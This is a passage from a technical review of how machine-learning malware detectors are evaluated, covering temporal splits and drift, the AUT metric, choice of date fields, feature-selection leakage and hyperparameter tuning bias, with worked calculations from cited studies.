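Drebin lost 0.38 and DeepDrebin 0.48 when every test app had to be newer than every training app. Some of this drop may come from having less training data rather than from removing knowledge of the future. Cross-validation trained each model on nine tenths of the collection, about 233,000 apps, while the time-ordered split trained on fewer than 60,000 apps from 2014. Allix and colleagues had avoided this problem by keeping the size of the training set constant.

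The temporal test also left the detectors unchanged for four years, which few companies would do. When Kan and colleagues retrained them every month on all the apps seen so far, the average monthly F1 over the four years was 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin. The test apps were still newer than the training apps, yet these scores are close to the cross-validated ones. Cross-validation therefore overstated performance greatly for detectors that were never updated, but only slightly for those retrained every month.

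Such updates take a lot of work, since someone would have to label 201,490 apps. Labelling only the 1% of each month's apps with the least certain predictions, 1,993 in total, gave averages of 0.63 and 0.65. All these figures assume that correct labels are available within a month. Kan and colleagues used labels collected after they had time to settle, and the results of Miller and colleagues suggest labels from the month itself would give lower scores.

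### Reducing a series of scores to one number

A temporal test gives a score for each month or week, and comparing detectors is easier with a single figure. Kan and colleagues proposed Area Under Time (AUT), the area under a plot of the score against time, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1. If the test period has N equal slots and P₁ to P_N are the scores in them, then

AUT = [(P₁ + P₂)/2 + (P₂ + P₃)/2 + … + (P_(N−1) + P_N)/2] / (N − 1)

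Suppose a detector has the following results over a year.

| Quarter | F1 | Files tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 2,900 |

The averages of neighbouring quarters are 0.85, 0.60 and 0.55, and AUT is their mean, 0.67. The third quarter has a third of the weight, although it supplied only 2% of the files. The first and last quarters count half as much as the other two because each enters only one of the averages.

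Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, object that AUT ignores the number of files in each period. Their example has two periods, one with 2 files and an F1 of 0, the other with 100 files and an F1 of 0.8. AUT is 0.40, even though nearly all the files come from the period with the good score. They weight each period's F1 by its share of the files instead, which gives 0.78. For the series above, their measure is

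(1,000 × 0.90 + 1,000 × 0.80 + 100 × 0.40 + 2,900 × 0.70) / 5,000 = 0.75

Real collections have such gaps. Chow and colleagues noticed that Transcendent, one of their two Android datasets, has only 75 apps from December 2016. Leaving out that month raised the AUT of the HCC detector from 0.46 to 0.49.

Weighting by files also has a drawback, because the number of files in a period often depends on how well the collecting went. In the invented series, the last quarter now has 58% of the weight. If that is only because a crawler worked better that autumn, the score mostly describes one quarter. Collecting the same number of files in each period avoids having to choose a weighting. If that isn't possible, researchers can merge very small periods with their neighbours and report both measures.

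Neither measure shows whether a detector is getting worse. Reversing the order of the four quarters leaves both at 0.67 and 0.75. A detector whose F1 falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.30 has an AUT of 0.60, which is higher than that of a detector that stays at 0.50 throughout. Kan and colleagues therefore also calculate AUT over shorter windows. For the models trained on 2014, the yearly values were:

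| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Over all four years, the two detectors scored almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.49, but DeepDrebin did better in 2016 and Drebin in 2017. Most of the loss came in the second and third years.

The choice of cut-off date also matters, because a training year may happen to be unusually informative or the following year may bring little change. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck". To measure its effect, they trained detectors on one year of Transcendent, tested them on the next, and moved both windows forward a year at a time. The table gives AUT for three of their five detectors.

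| Training year and test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin | MalScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, 2015 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 2015, 2016 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 2016, 2017 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 2017, 2018 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

MalScan would have ranked first in a test on 2018 alone, but it trailed Drebin by at least 0.10 in every other year. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several cut-off dates. Four splits give only rough estimates of these, but reporting them would still prevent a ranking based on one unrepresentative year.

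### Where drift was weaker

Kan and colleagues expected Windows programs and PDF documents to change more slowly than Android apps, because Windows versions last longer and the PDF format is stable. For Windows, they combined files from the two older EMBER collections, 255,499 benign and 148,231 malicious. They trained gradient-boosted trees on the first three months of 2017 and tested them on the following 21 months. The AUT was 0.80, compared with 0.61 for Drebin over its first 24 months.

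F1 fell after January 2018 and then settled at a lower level, mainly because recall dropped. Kan and colleagues take this as evidence of drift, but EMBER's creators had also made the 2018 files harder to classify, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall was due to time. Drift alone may have had an even smaller effect than the measured fall.

The PDF study used 1,465,737 benign and 102,234 malicious documents gathered over 14 weeks in 2012. Its detector, Hidost, describes each document by its internal structure. When trained on the first four weeks and tested on the next ten, Hidost had an AUT of 0.97, with small dips in the third and fifth weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that the features may be robust, or that ten weeks may be too short for drift to appear.

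Their own Android results support the second explanation. Drebin's AUT was 0.75 in the first three months after training and 0.74 in each of the next two three-month periods, then fell to 0.62. The detector had lost nearly half its score by the third year, but a study that stopped after nine months would have found almost no drift.

For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on files from 52 weeks, up to 21 September 2024, and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks. It caught 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%, and the area under its ROC curve was above 0.99. They conclude that the features resist drift over short periods. The result is consistent with that, but here too, a random split of the same files would be needed to measure how much the time gap affected performance. The team removed near-duplicates only within each week, so a test file could still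 have a close copy among the training files from an earlier week.

New malware families were harder to detect. Joyce and colleagues found 75 families that had at least ten files in the test set and none in training. When they tested on these 2,709 files and the 303,000 benign test files, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.8992, compared with 0.9971 on the full test set. Part of that drop occurred because malware's share of the files fell from 50% to 0.9%. Average recall over a few weeks can also be high even when a detector does poorly on new families, because they may be a small share of the malware. Here they made up only 0.9% of the malicious test files, so missing all of them would have lowered overall recall by less than one percentage point.

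EMBER2024 orders its files by date, but it waits 30 days before labelling them, so the benign labels for the last weeks of training come from scans made during the test period. The dataset therefore doesn't meet the second rule of Miller and colleagues. Waiting makes the labels more accurate, but it also means that nobody could have trained exactly this detector on 21 September.

### Thirty Windows detectors on later files

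EXE-Bench, published in July 2026, is the largest recent comparison of Windows detectors over time. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on the same files so that differences in data could not affect the ranking. They recovered 749,986 of the labelled programs in EMBER 2017, 53% of them malicious, and split them at random into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. For six of the detectors, including the five in the table below, they set the decision threshold at a false positive rate of 1%. The other 24 classify several altered copies or pieces of each file and take a majority vote, a rule Ponte and colleagues left unchanged.

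The later files came from another collection, Speakeasy, gathered in January and April 2022. Its programs were sorted by the compile date recorded in each file into ten four-month periods, from January 2019 to April 2022. Each detector's time score is its F1 averaged over these periods, weighted by the number of files in each. The table shows five of the detectors.

| Detector | Input | F1 on the random test set | Time score, 2019–2022 |
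|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER trees | EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| NGramConv | Raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| BBDnn | Raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| MalConv | Raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| ResNet18 | Bytes as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 |

The EMBER trees and MalConv had the same rounded F1 of 0.99 on the random test set, but their scores were 0.26 apart on the later files. Results on the random split could not show that one detector would do far better than the other on later files, which is a strong reason to test on such files even when the only goal is to rank detectors.

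The drop is harder to interpret because the source of the files changed along with their date. EMBER and Speakeasy come from different collectors, and detectors can lose much of their recall when tested on a different collection from the one they were trained on, as Vieira and colleagues found in their transfer experiment. Testing on Speakeasy files from 2017 would have shown how much of the drop came from the change of source.

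The malware share also varied between periods, so the score on the time-based split can fall without any change in the programs. Publishing recall and the false positive rate for each period would have been more informative.

F1 rose and fell from one period to the next for the six detectors with the best time scores, whereas the Android detectors had got steadily worse in their first years. Ponte and colleagues suggest that forged dates and small periods may explain the fluctuations, and changes in the mix of files would have the same effect. The time score weights each period by its number of programs, so the first four months of 2022, with 18,864 of the 43,504 programs in the ten periods, account for 43% of it.

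### Which date should count?

A temporal split is reliable only if the files' dates are accurate. Windows programs carry a compile date in the header, but anyone can overwrite it. If a malware author gives a 2022 program the date 2017, it may end up in the training set and expose the detector to malware from the test period. Splitting by the date a program was first submitted to VirusTotal can cause the opposite error. A program built in 2017 but first submitted in 2022 would go into the test set, where a detector trained on its relatives from 2017 could easily recognise it.

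A first submission date proves that the file existed by then, but not that it was new. Ponte and colleagues considered using these dates for Speakeasy but found only a third of the programs on VirusTotal. Of those, 45% were first submitted after the dataset was collected, so they must have existed earlier. They used compile dates instead and discarded those that were implausibly old or in the future. This removes the most obvious forgeries but leaves any false date that looks reasonable.

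Kan and colleagues dated Android apps by when their compiled code was last modified. For all 25,000 apps they checked, this date matched the date VirusTotal first recorded the app. They advise researchers to choose the most reliable date available, discard impossible dates, and check whether an app uses functions that did not exist on its supposed date. The code date is less useful for newer apps because Android development tools released after 2016 remove it by default.

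Chow and colleagues used 430,000 apps from 2021 to 2023 to test how closely other dates match an app's upload date, the day it appeared on Google Play. Their similarity measure is 1 if two kinds of date assign the same apps to each month. For malware, VirusTotal's first submission dates scored between 0.14 and 0.23, depending on the year, while AndroZoo's download dates scored between 0.58 and 0.71. Even after allowing for delays, VirusTotal's dates for the 2023 malware matched the upload dates no better than random later dates did. The team recommends upload dates for modeling what an app store receives.

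Old malware also keeps reappearing, which makes the code date misleading in another way. Chow and colleagues drew new samples of apps dated 2014 to 2018 from AndroZoo's collection as it stood in 2019 and as it stood in 2025. The 2025 samples contained more malware that was dated 2017 or 2018 but came from families already present in 2014 than the 2019 samples did. Two researchers who follow the same sampling rules in different years can therefore get test sets of different difficulty.

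The right date depends on what the test is meant to show. Researchers studying how malware evolves need the date each program was written, while those testing a scanner need the date each file reached it. In a scanner test, a five-year-old program that arrives today belongs in today's test. EMBER2024 takes this second approach and dates each file by its first submission to VirusTotal. Its number of files and share of malware are the same every week, so neither can cause a change in score, and weighting periods by their number of files makes no difference.

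Chow and colleagues applied their own advice to Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023. They dated apps by when they were uploaded, counted an app as malicious if at least two antivirus products flagged it, and calculated the smallest sample of each class that would represent the store. They then added benign apps until malware made up 10% of the dataset, or 19,645 of 196,450 apps. Averaged over the yearly splits, AUT was 0.43 for Drebin and 0.46 for HCC. Without the added benign apps, malware made up 42% of the sample and AUT was 0.59 for Drebin and 0.60 for HCC, partly because a larger malware share raises precision.

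Sampling apps from the whole store without regard to class produced only 206 malicious apps over three years, fewer than six a month. Drebin's average AUT on this sample was 0.09. A temporal test needs enough malware in every period, as well as enough files overall.

### When a random split is the right test

Some detectors are used on old files. For example, an app store may want to search its existing catalogue for malware that earlier checks missed. It already has labelled apps from every year to train on, so a random split of the catalogue resembles the task, provided that near-duplicates stay on the same side of the split. Allix and colleagues accept this use of later knowledge, but point out that it doesn't stop malicious apps from reaching the public.

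An antivirus company may also need to know whether a new model still detects old threats that remain in circulation. Kan and colleagues suggest a variant of the ordering rule that uses two test sets, one older than the training files and one newer. The two scores should stay separate, because averaging them would let good results on old malware hide poor results on new malware.

Random splits are also valid when the files don't change over the period studied. Cross-validation then uses a small collection efficiently, and there is no future knowledge to leak. But a good cross-validated score doesn't show that the files stayed the same, since it would be high with or without drift. To check for drift, researchers have to compare that score with one from a temporal test.

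Such a comparison is most useful if only the dates of the training files differ. A researcher could set aside half the apps from the last six months as a fixed test set. One model would train on 50,000 older apps, and another on 50,000 apps drawn from both the older apps and the remaining recent ones. Both training sets would have the same share of malware. The difference between the two models' test scores would show how much the recent examples helped. The drop from 0.85 to 0.47 reported by Kan and colleagues doesn't show this, because the size of the training set and the test apps also changed.

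## Can choosing features before the split leak the answer?

Researchers often choose or compute features before they split the files, so test files can influence a model without being in its training set. Detectors based on byte n-grams have to select from a very large number of features. In *Learning to detect and classify malicious executables in the wild*, Kolter and Maloof (2006) found 255 million distinct four-byte sequences in 3,622 programs. They ranked the sequences by how well each separated malicious from benign programs and kept the best 500.

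A ranking like this learns from data, just as a classifier does. If it covers every file, the labels of the test files help decide which features the classifier receives. The same rule applies to building a vocabulary of strings, weighting the strings, rescaling features and merging them into fewer numbers. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, give the correct order:

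1. Work out the preprocessing from the training files alone, including which features to keep and how to rescale them.
2. Apply it to the training files and train the model.
3. Apply the same preprocessing, unchanged, to the test files and score the predictions.

In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher repeats all three steps in every round, which can produce ten different lists of features.

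### A detector for random numbers

A well-known textbook simulation shows the leak using 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 features, all random numbers unrelated to the classes. Any classifier's true error rate is therefore 50%. The wrong procedure picks the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the labels across all 50 samples, then cross-validates a classifier that gives each sample the label of its nearest neighbour. The average cross-validated error over repeated simulations is 3%.

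Among 5,000 random features, some correlate with the labels by chance. Because the selection used all 50 samples, these correlations also hold in the samples that cross-validation later sets aside. In ten samples drawn at random from the 50, the chosen features had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the labels. When the selection used only the other 40 samples, the average was about zero.

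*Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* summarises Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), who found the same fault in studies of gene activity. The studies had fewer than 100 samples and between 2,000 and 7,000 features. Selecting features on all samples before cross-validation gave error rates close to zero. The error was 15 to 20 percentage points higher on samples kept out of the feature selection. In the dataset with the most features per sample, the cross-validated error could be zero even after the labels were scrambled.

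Malware researchers can check whether test labels are leaking into the model by shuffling the labels of all the files and repeating the whole experiment, including the feature selection. On a balanced test set, accuracy should fall to about 50%, and a clearly higher score means that the labels are leaking. The check can't reveal leaks through steps that don't use the labels.

### When chance correlations matter

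Over n samples, the correlation between a random feature and the labels varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of p such correlations lies about √(2 ln p) standard deviations from zero, so

strongest chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln p / n)

This approximation gives 0.58 for the textbook simulation, which is slightly too high because the approximation works best with many samples. It gives 0.005 for EMBER's 2,381 features and 600,000 labelled training files. The number of files matters much more than the number of features, which enters only through its logarithm.

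A detector can combine thousands of features that are each nearly useless alone, with a correlation of only 0.01. Suppose it gives equal votes to k independent features with an average chance correlation of r. On average, the total falls √k × r standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary. The best 10,000 of 2 million random features over 57,740 apps would have an average correlation of about 0.013. Their total would fall √10,000 × 0.013 = 1.3 standard deviations on the correct side, so the vote would be right about 90% of the time.

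The table repeats this calculation with as many random features as real collections have, and with classes of equal size. It shows what would happen if someone selected the features using the test labels, which is not how these studies got their results.

| Collection | Features | Samples | Strongest chance correlation | Features kept | Apparent accuracy on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook simulation | 5,000 | 50 | 0.58 | 100 | Over 99% |
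| Kolter and Maloof | 255 million | 3,622 | 0.10 | 500 | 97% |
| Kan and colleagues, 2014 apps | 2 million | 57,740 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 90% |
| EMBER 2018 | 2,381 | 600,000 | 0.005 | 384 | 52% |

The danger is smaller for real files than in the two middle rows, because many strings in real files are rare and many occur together. In the 400,000 training files that Raff and colleagues got from an antivirus company, 88% of the six-byte sequences occurred in only one file. Still, a leak remains possible with tens of thousands of files when the list of kept features is long. For EMBER's features, the leak from chance correlations is negligible.

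The Stanford course notes *K-fold cross-validation* report an error of 3% in a simulation that kept the best 20 of 1,000 random measurements on 200 people. The calculation gives about 20%, so 3% looks too low for that many people. In the simulation, selecting the measurements within each round of cross-validation brought the error close to the true 50%.

### Strings that become common later

Using more files reduces chance correlations but does not remove a second leak. Some strings really do identify malware in the test set, and a researcher who ranks strings using all the files learns which ones before the detector is tested.

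Kolter and Maloof ranked byte sequences by information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a file contains a sequence reduces uncertainty about its class. Let v record whether the sequence is present and C whether the file is malicious. Then

information gain = sum over all v and C of P(v, C) × log₂ [P(v, C) / (P(v) × P(C))]

The result is 0 if the sequence is unrelated to the class, and 1 bit if the classes are equally large and the sequence separates them perfectly.

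Suppose the training and test sets each have 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign apps. A new malware family appears just before the training period ends, with three apps in the training set and 600 in the test set. All 603 contain the same server address, which no other app contains. On the training files, the address has an information gain of 0.0003 bits, probably too little to make a short list of features. On all the files together, it has 0.031 bits, about a hundred times as much. A researcher who ranks features using all the files will therefore probably keep the address. The detector can then learn from the three training apps that the address indicates malware and catch the other 600, which are 12% of the malware in the test set.

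If the address occurred in no training app, keeping it would usually make no difference, because a linear model or a decision tree gives no weight to a string that is absent from every training file. Drebin's original vocabulary was therefore harmless in itself, although it included every string in the collection. Since it left none out, the test files could not affect which strings were kept.

### Steps that ignore the labels

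Some preprocessing steps, such as rescaling and principal component analysis, use only the features' values and never the labels. Principal component analysis replaces many features with a few combinations that capture most of their variation. Moscovich and Rosset showed that running label-free steps before cross-validation can bias the result in either direction, although one widely used textbook describes label-free feature filtering at that stage as safe.

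In one of their examples, a model predicts a number that depends only on an item's category, and all categories are equally common. Before the split, the researcher merges every category that occurs only once in the dataset into a "rare" group, for which the model can only guess. With 20 categories, 20 training items and one test item, the test item has a 36% chance of landing in the rare group, which happens if no training item shares its category. A new item from outside the dataset has a 72% chance, because it lands there if its category occurs at most once among the 21 items. The measured test error is therefore half the true error.

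A malware vocabulary limited to strings found in at least two files has the same flaw if the researcher counts test files along with training files. A string that occurs in one training file and one test file then stays in the vocabulary, while a string that occurs in one training file and a program scanned next year would be left out.

When Moscovich and Rosset instead kept the features with the highest variance, the test error came out too high. This bias disappeared as the number of samples grew with the number of features fixed. It was also close to zero when the selection hardly depended on the sample. In a superconductor dataset, for example, the ten features with the highest variance were the same in 995 of 1,000 random samples of 20 materials. Similarly, rescaling EMBER's features using all the files would probably make little difference in most cases, because leaving out the test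 files would barely move the averages. Moscovich and Rosset also cite an earlier study of gene data in which principal component analysis on the full dataset made cross-validation too optimistic.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues call it a common mistake to compute tf-idf weights over an entire dataset. A string's weight is how often it occurs in a file, multiplied by a factor that is larger for strings found in few files. The factor is usually the logarithm of the total number of files divided by the number containing the string. If 10 of 8,000 training files contain a string, the factor is ln(800), or 6.7. If 500 of 2,000 test files also contain it and the researcher computes the factor over all 10,000 files, it falls to 3.0. The test files have then changed the model's input, although it is hard to predict whether the score will rise or fall.

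Removing unusual files before the split can leak information in the same way. Arp, Quiring and colleagues warn against using statistics from the complete dataset to identify outliers, because nobody would have those statistics at training time. They advise setting the test files aside early in data collection and storing them separately until the final evaluation.

Software documentation can encourage this mistake. Moscovich and Rosset point out that the user guide for LIBSVM, a popular package for support vector machines, recommends rescaling the whole dataset before cross-validation. Other tools, such as the pipelines in the Python library scikit-learn, repeat the preprocessing within each round of cross-validation.

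EMBER avoids the problem for names because its hash function was fixed in advance. A name goes into the same bin whatever else is in the collection, even if it first appears in the test set, so nobody has to build a vocabulary or decide which names to keep. A researcher who then selects or rescales EMBER's features must still use only the training files to do so.

### A measured violation in network traffic

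Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026), in *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, measured the effect of including test data in a step that uses no labels. The task was to recognise encrypted traffic between infected computers and servers running Cobalt Strike, a toolkit for controlling other machines. The data were 17,577 network flows, which are records of connections between computers rather than program files, from 62 recordings of real incidents. They kept all flows from one recording on the same side of each split.

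Some of the features were text, such as the server's name and a fingerprint of its reply when the encrypted connection began. The researchers replaced each text value with its frequency in the data. They first did this correctly, counting only the training recordings and giving any value missing from them a frequency of zero. They then deliberately counted across all 62 recordings before the split, which raised F1 by 0.28 for a model using features of the connection's opening exchange. Combining these features with traffic statistics raised F1 by only 0.022 over the best single feature set.

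Counting fingerprints uses no labels, but some fingerprints occurred almost only in attack traffic, so their frequencies carried information about the class. This effect was probably stronger because the flows were spread unevenly. The 9,688 attack flows came from about 90 combinations of recording, source, destination and port, or about 108 per combination, while the 7,889 benign flows came from about 2,040 combinations, or about four per combination. A value that occurs often is therefore more likely to belong to an attack. If only the training recordings are counted, which is the correct procedure, a fingerprint found only in the test recordings gets a zero whether it is malicious or not. Counting all the recordings gives it a number that can help separate the classes.

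The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is harder to interpret. With the correct procedure, the two models trained on these features had F1 scores of 0.762 and 0.829. Adding 0.28 to either would exceed 1, the highest possible F1, so the increase must have started from a lower score, which Nguyen-Huu and colleagues do not report. The increase is also weak evidence about EMBER's hashed names, which do not depend on how common a name is across the collection.

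### Which files the malware studies used

Kolter and Maloof ranked their byte sequences using only the training programs in each round of ten-fold cross-validation, so the ranking did not leak test labels. They had already chosen the sequence length (four bytes) and the number of sequences to keep (500) in experiments on 1,037 programs, which Raff and colleagues describe as a subset of the data. Some test programs therefore influenced these two settings, but that leaks far less than using their labels to pick individual sequences.

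Kolter and Maloof also tested on 291 malicious programs discovered after they had gathered their collection, so these programs could not have affected the feature selection. Their best model caught 98% of them at a target false positive rate of 5%.

Most later work on byte n-grams also ranked the sequences, kept a few hundred and tested by cross-validation or on a random split. Such a study leaks if it ranked the sequences before splitting the files. Raff and colleagues chose their 200,000 candidate sequences from training files and tested on separate sets. They compared several ranking rules by cross-validation on the company's training files. Taking the sequences found in the most files, which requires no labels, gave an accuracy of 96.6%, against 95.2% for information gain. The rules finished in a similar order on the test files. Ignoring the labels at this stage therefore did not lower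 accuracy, and it removes the most direct way for test labels to leak.

Selecting features correctly doesn't ensure that they work on other files. Raff and colleagues also trained Kolter and Maloof's method on the company's files, using six-byte sequences. Their own model was 92.5% accurate on the company's test files and caught 81.2% of the Open Malware files, while Kolter and Maloof's method was 85.5% accurate and caught 49.5%. They suspected that 500 sequences were too few and that the more flexible model had overfitted.

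Kan and colleagues chose their 10,000 Drebin features using only apps from 2014. On apps from 2015 to 2018, precision, recall and F1 were largely the same as with all two million features. No test app influenced the selection, so it cannot have inflated the scores in their time-ordered tests.

Kan and colleagues then used the same 10,000 features in their other experiments, where the test apps were less completely separated from the apps used to choose the features. In cross-validation over all five years, about 22% of the test apps came from 2014, so their labels had helped choose the features. This may have raised the F1 of 0.85 a little, but the features also lacked strings that first appeared after 2014, which may have lowered it. The fixed list also limited the detectors they retrained every month, because they could not add new strings to it. A company that reselected features from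 its training files at each update might therefore do better than these results suggest.

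## How can tuning on validation data mislead?

Researchers usually try several versions of a detector, with different tree depths, learning rates, feature lists and thresholds, and keep the one that scores best on some set of files. That best score is partly luck, so on average it overstates how well the chosen version will do on other files. Whether the published figure is inflated in this way depends on whether the researcher measures the chosen version on files that weren't used to choose it.

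| Practice | Files used to choose | Files used for the published score | Bias in the published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning on the test set | Test files | The same test files | Too high |
| Reporting the best validation score | Validation files | The same validation files | Too high |
| Tuning on validation files, then testing once | Validation files | Untouched test files | None, for files like the test files |
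| Nested cross-validation | Part of each round's training files | Files left out of that round | Slightly too low |

Tuning on the test set and reporting the best validation score are the same mistake, because in both cases the researcher scores a detector on the same files used to select it. Arp, Quiring and colleagues warn against using test files to choose hyperparameters or thresholds, and consider a separate validation set enough to prevent the problem.

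Testing once on untouched files removes the bias because luck on the validation files doesn't carry over to the test files. But the chosen settings may still be poor. Validation files have a particular malware share, age and origin, and tuning selects the settings that suit them. Suppose a random split puts near-copies of training files in the validation set. Very deep trees, which can memorise individual files, will score well there, so tuning will favour them even if shallower trees would catch more of next year's malware. If the test files come from the same random split, the test score will be high too, and the researcher won't see the problem.

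### The best of fifty scores

Suppose a researcher tries m settings that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of p, and scores each one on its own set of n files. Each score varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). On average, the best score is

expected best score ≈ p + a × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here a is the expected value of the largest of m random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000.

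Suppose a researcher tries 50 settings, each with a true accuracy of 95%, and scores each one on 500 files. The standard error of each score is 0.97 percentage points, and the best score averages about 97.2%. Tuning seems to have cut the error rate from 5% to 2.8%, but the true error rate is still 5%. With 50,000 files per setting, the best score averages 95.2%.

| Settings tried | 500 files each | 5,000 files each | 50,000 files each |
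|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.5% | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| 50 | 97.2% | 95.7% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 98.2% | 96.0% | 95.3% |

The number of files affects the excess more than the number of settings does. Trying 20 times as many settings raises the excess by less than half, while using 100 times as many files cuts it to a tenth.

Researchers normally score all their settings on one shared validation set, which makes the excess smaller. Most settings fail on the same difficult files, so their scores rise and fall together, and the best one stands out less. If ρ is the correlation between any two settings' scores, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Suppose each setting misclassifies 25 of the 500 files, and any two settings share 20 of those errors. The correlation is then about 0.79, and the best of 50 scores averages 96.0% instead of 97.2%. The shared files may also happen to be easier or harder than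 usual. This shifts every score equally, by about 0.9 points in either direction, so it doesn't favour any setting.

Luck can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose one of the 50 settings has a true score of 95.5% and the others 95%. If each setting were tested on its own 500 files, the better one would score highest only about 6% of the time. That would rise to about 15% if all the settings shared one set of 500 with the overlap above, and to more than 99% if each had its own 50,000 files.

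Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, demonstrated this kind of loss on artificial data for which they could calculate the true error. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples and trained a classifier on each. An optimiser adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the four-fold cross-validation error. Averaged over the datasets, this error fell with every step, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the optimiser had begun to fit the peculiarities of each sample. On some datasets, this overfitting increased the true error substantially.

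Cawley and Talbot concluded from this and further tests on 13 standard datasets that the effect is often as large as the difference between one learning algorithm and another. The training sets in those tests had between 140 and 1,300 examples. EMBER 2018 has 600,000 labelled training files, so a researcher who sets aside a tenth of them for validation should see a much smaller effect when comparing accuracies. However, related files reduce the benefit of a large validation set. If each setting tends to catch or miss a whole malware family, a validation set with 20 families gives closer to 20 independent results than thousands.

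### Choices that people don't count as tuning

Researchers often try more settings than they report. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often try different ways of preparing the data by hand without realising that this is tuning. A malware researcher might compare two ways of rescaling features, or a list of 256 features with one of 384, and keep whichever gives the better result. Each alternative counts as another setting tried, even if the final paper mentions only the winner. Ranking features on all the files before the split is a separate fault, because it leaks test labels even if the researcher tries only one list.

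Sauer and colleagues measured the effect on medical data, using decision trees to predict the daily cost of caring for palliative patients. They tried 16 ways of preparing the data, kept the one with the best score on the training data, and compared that score with the result on new patients. With 362 training records, the share of cost variation that the tree seemed to explain was too high by a median of 0.253. Without tuning, the excess was 0.184. Most of the excess therefore came from scoring a tree on its own training data, but choosing among the preparation methods added about 0.07.

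### Nested cross-validation

A small collection may not have enough files for separate validation and test sets. If the researcher uses ordinary cross-validation both to choose the settings and to produce the published score, that score has the bias described above. Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the whole search in every round:

1. Divide the files into ten parts and set one part aside for testing.
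2. Within the other nine parts, run a second cross-validation to compare the settings, and pick the best.
3. Train a model with that setting on all nine parts and score it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the ten parts set aside in turn, and average the ten scores.

Each score comes from files that were not used to choose the model's settings. Cawley and Talbot say that choosing settings is part of training and that the researcher must repeat it for every new sample of files. The average score is slightly low because each model trains on only nine tenths of the files.

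The procedure takes a lot of computing. Sauer and colleagues compared 60 settings using ten outer parts and two inner parts. In each of the ten rounds, they trained 120 models to choose a setting and one more to test it, for a total of 1,210 models. Comparing the same settings by ordinary ten-fold cross-validation takes 600. They used just two inner parts because the inner search has to find a good setting but doesn't need to measure its accuracy precisely.

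The result is also harder to interpret. The settings may differ from round to round, so the average describes the tuning procedure rather than any single detector that a company could install. A researcher who tuned by hand also can't easily repeat the same decisions ten times.

Nested cross-validation doesn't fix the problems of a random split. A version that keeps the data in time order would train on January to June, choose settings on July, test on August, and then move all three periods forward by a month. Kan and colleagues applied the same idea when they used their most recent training files to tune the share of malware in their training set.

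### A study that tuned on its test files

In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) deliberately tuned on their test files and explained why. They wanted to know whether they could use a concept drift detector to decide when to retrain a model. Their models distinguished one Android malware family from another, not malware from benign apps.

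Berruz Chungata and colleagues took the five largest families in a public collection and compared them in pairs. For each pair, they sorted one family's apps by date and cut them into batches of 50, with the first 30 apps in each batch for training and the last 20 for testing. To every batch they added the same 50 apps from the other family, again 30 for training and 20 for testing. An automatic search then tried up to 100 settings for each model and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the 40 test apps. They say they had too few apps for a validation set, and that readers should treat the results as an "oracle-style upper bound", not as a realistic procedure.

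Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared three policies: never retraining, retraining on every batch, and retraining only when a drift detector signalled a change. For a small neural network, average accuracy was 82.5% without retraining and 96.7% with retraining on every batch. With the three drift detectors, it was between 93.8% and 94.9%. They argue that these comparisons hold despite the tuning because they tuned in a similar way under every policy, so any change in accuracy should come from the drift detection.

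The tuning probably didn't raise all the scores equally, as that conclusion requires. For the model that was never retrained, the search used only the first batch, so the dated apps in later batches had no influence on its settings. Under constant retraining, the search tuned a new model on each batch's test apps and then scored it on those same apps. A drift detector that signals more often also gets more of these specially tuned models. The phrase "upper bound" suits the constantly retrained models but not necessarily the model that was never retrained, because another setting might have done better on later batches.

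The excess could be several points. With 40 test apps, each app counts for 2.5 points of accuracy. If 100 settings all have a true accuracy of 90% and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the best score will average about 3.8 points too high. Averaging over many batches doesn't remove the excess, because the error is in the same direction each time.

The 14-point gap between never retraining and always retraining is probably too large for tuning to explain, so the conclusion that retraining helps seems sound. The ranking of the drift detectors is much less certain. The best of them, a one-class support vector machine that counts unusual apps, led to an accuracy of 94.86%, against 94.80% for a clustering method and 93.80% for a statistical test. But the researchers tried 540 settings for the support vector machine, 240 for the clustering method and 100 for the statistical test, and judged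 them by the same test accuracies, so the support vector machine had the most chances to come first by luck.

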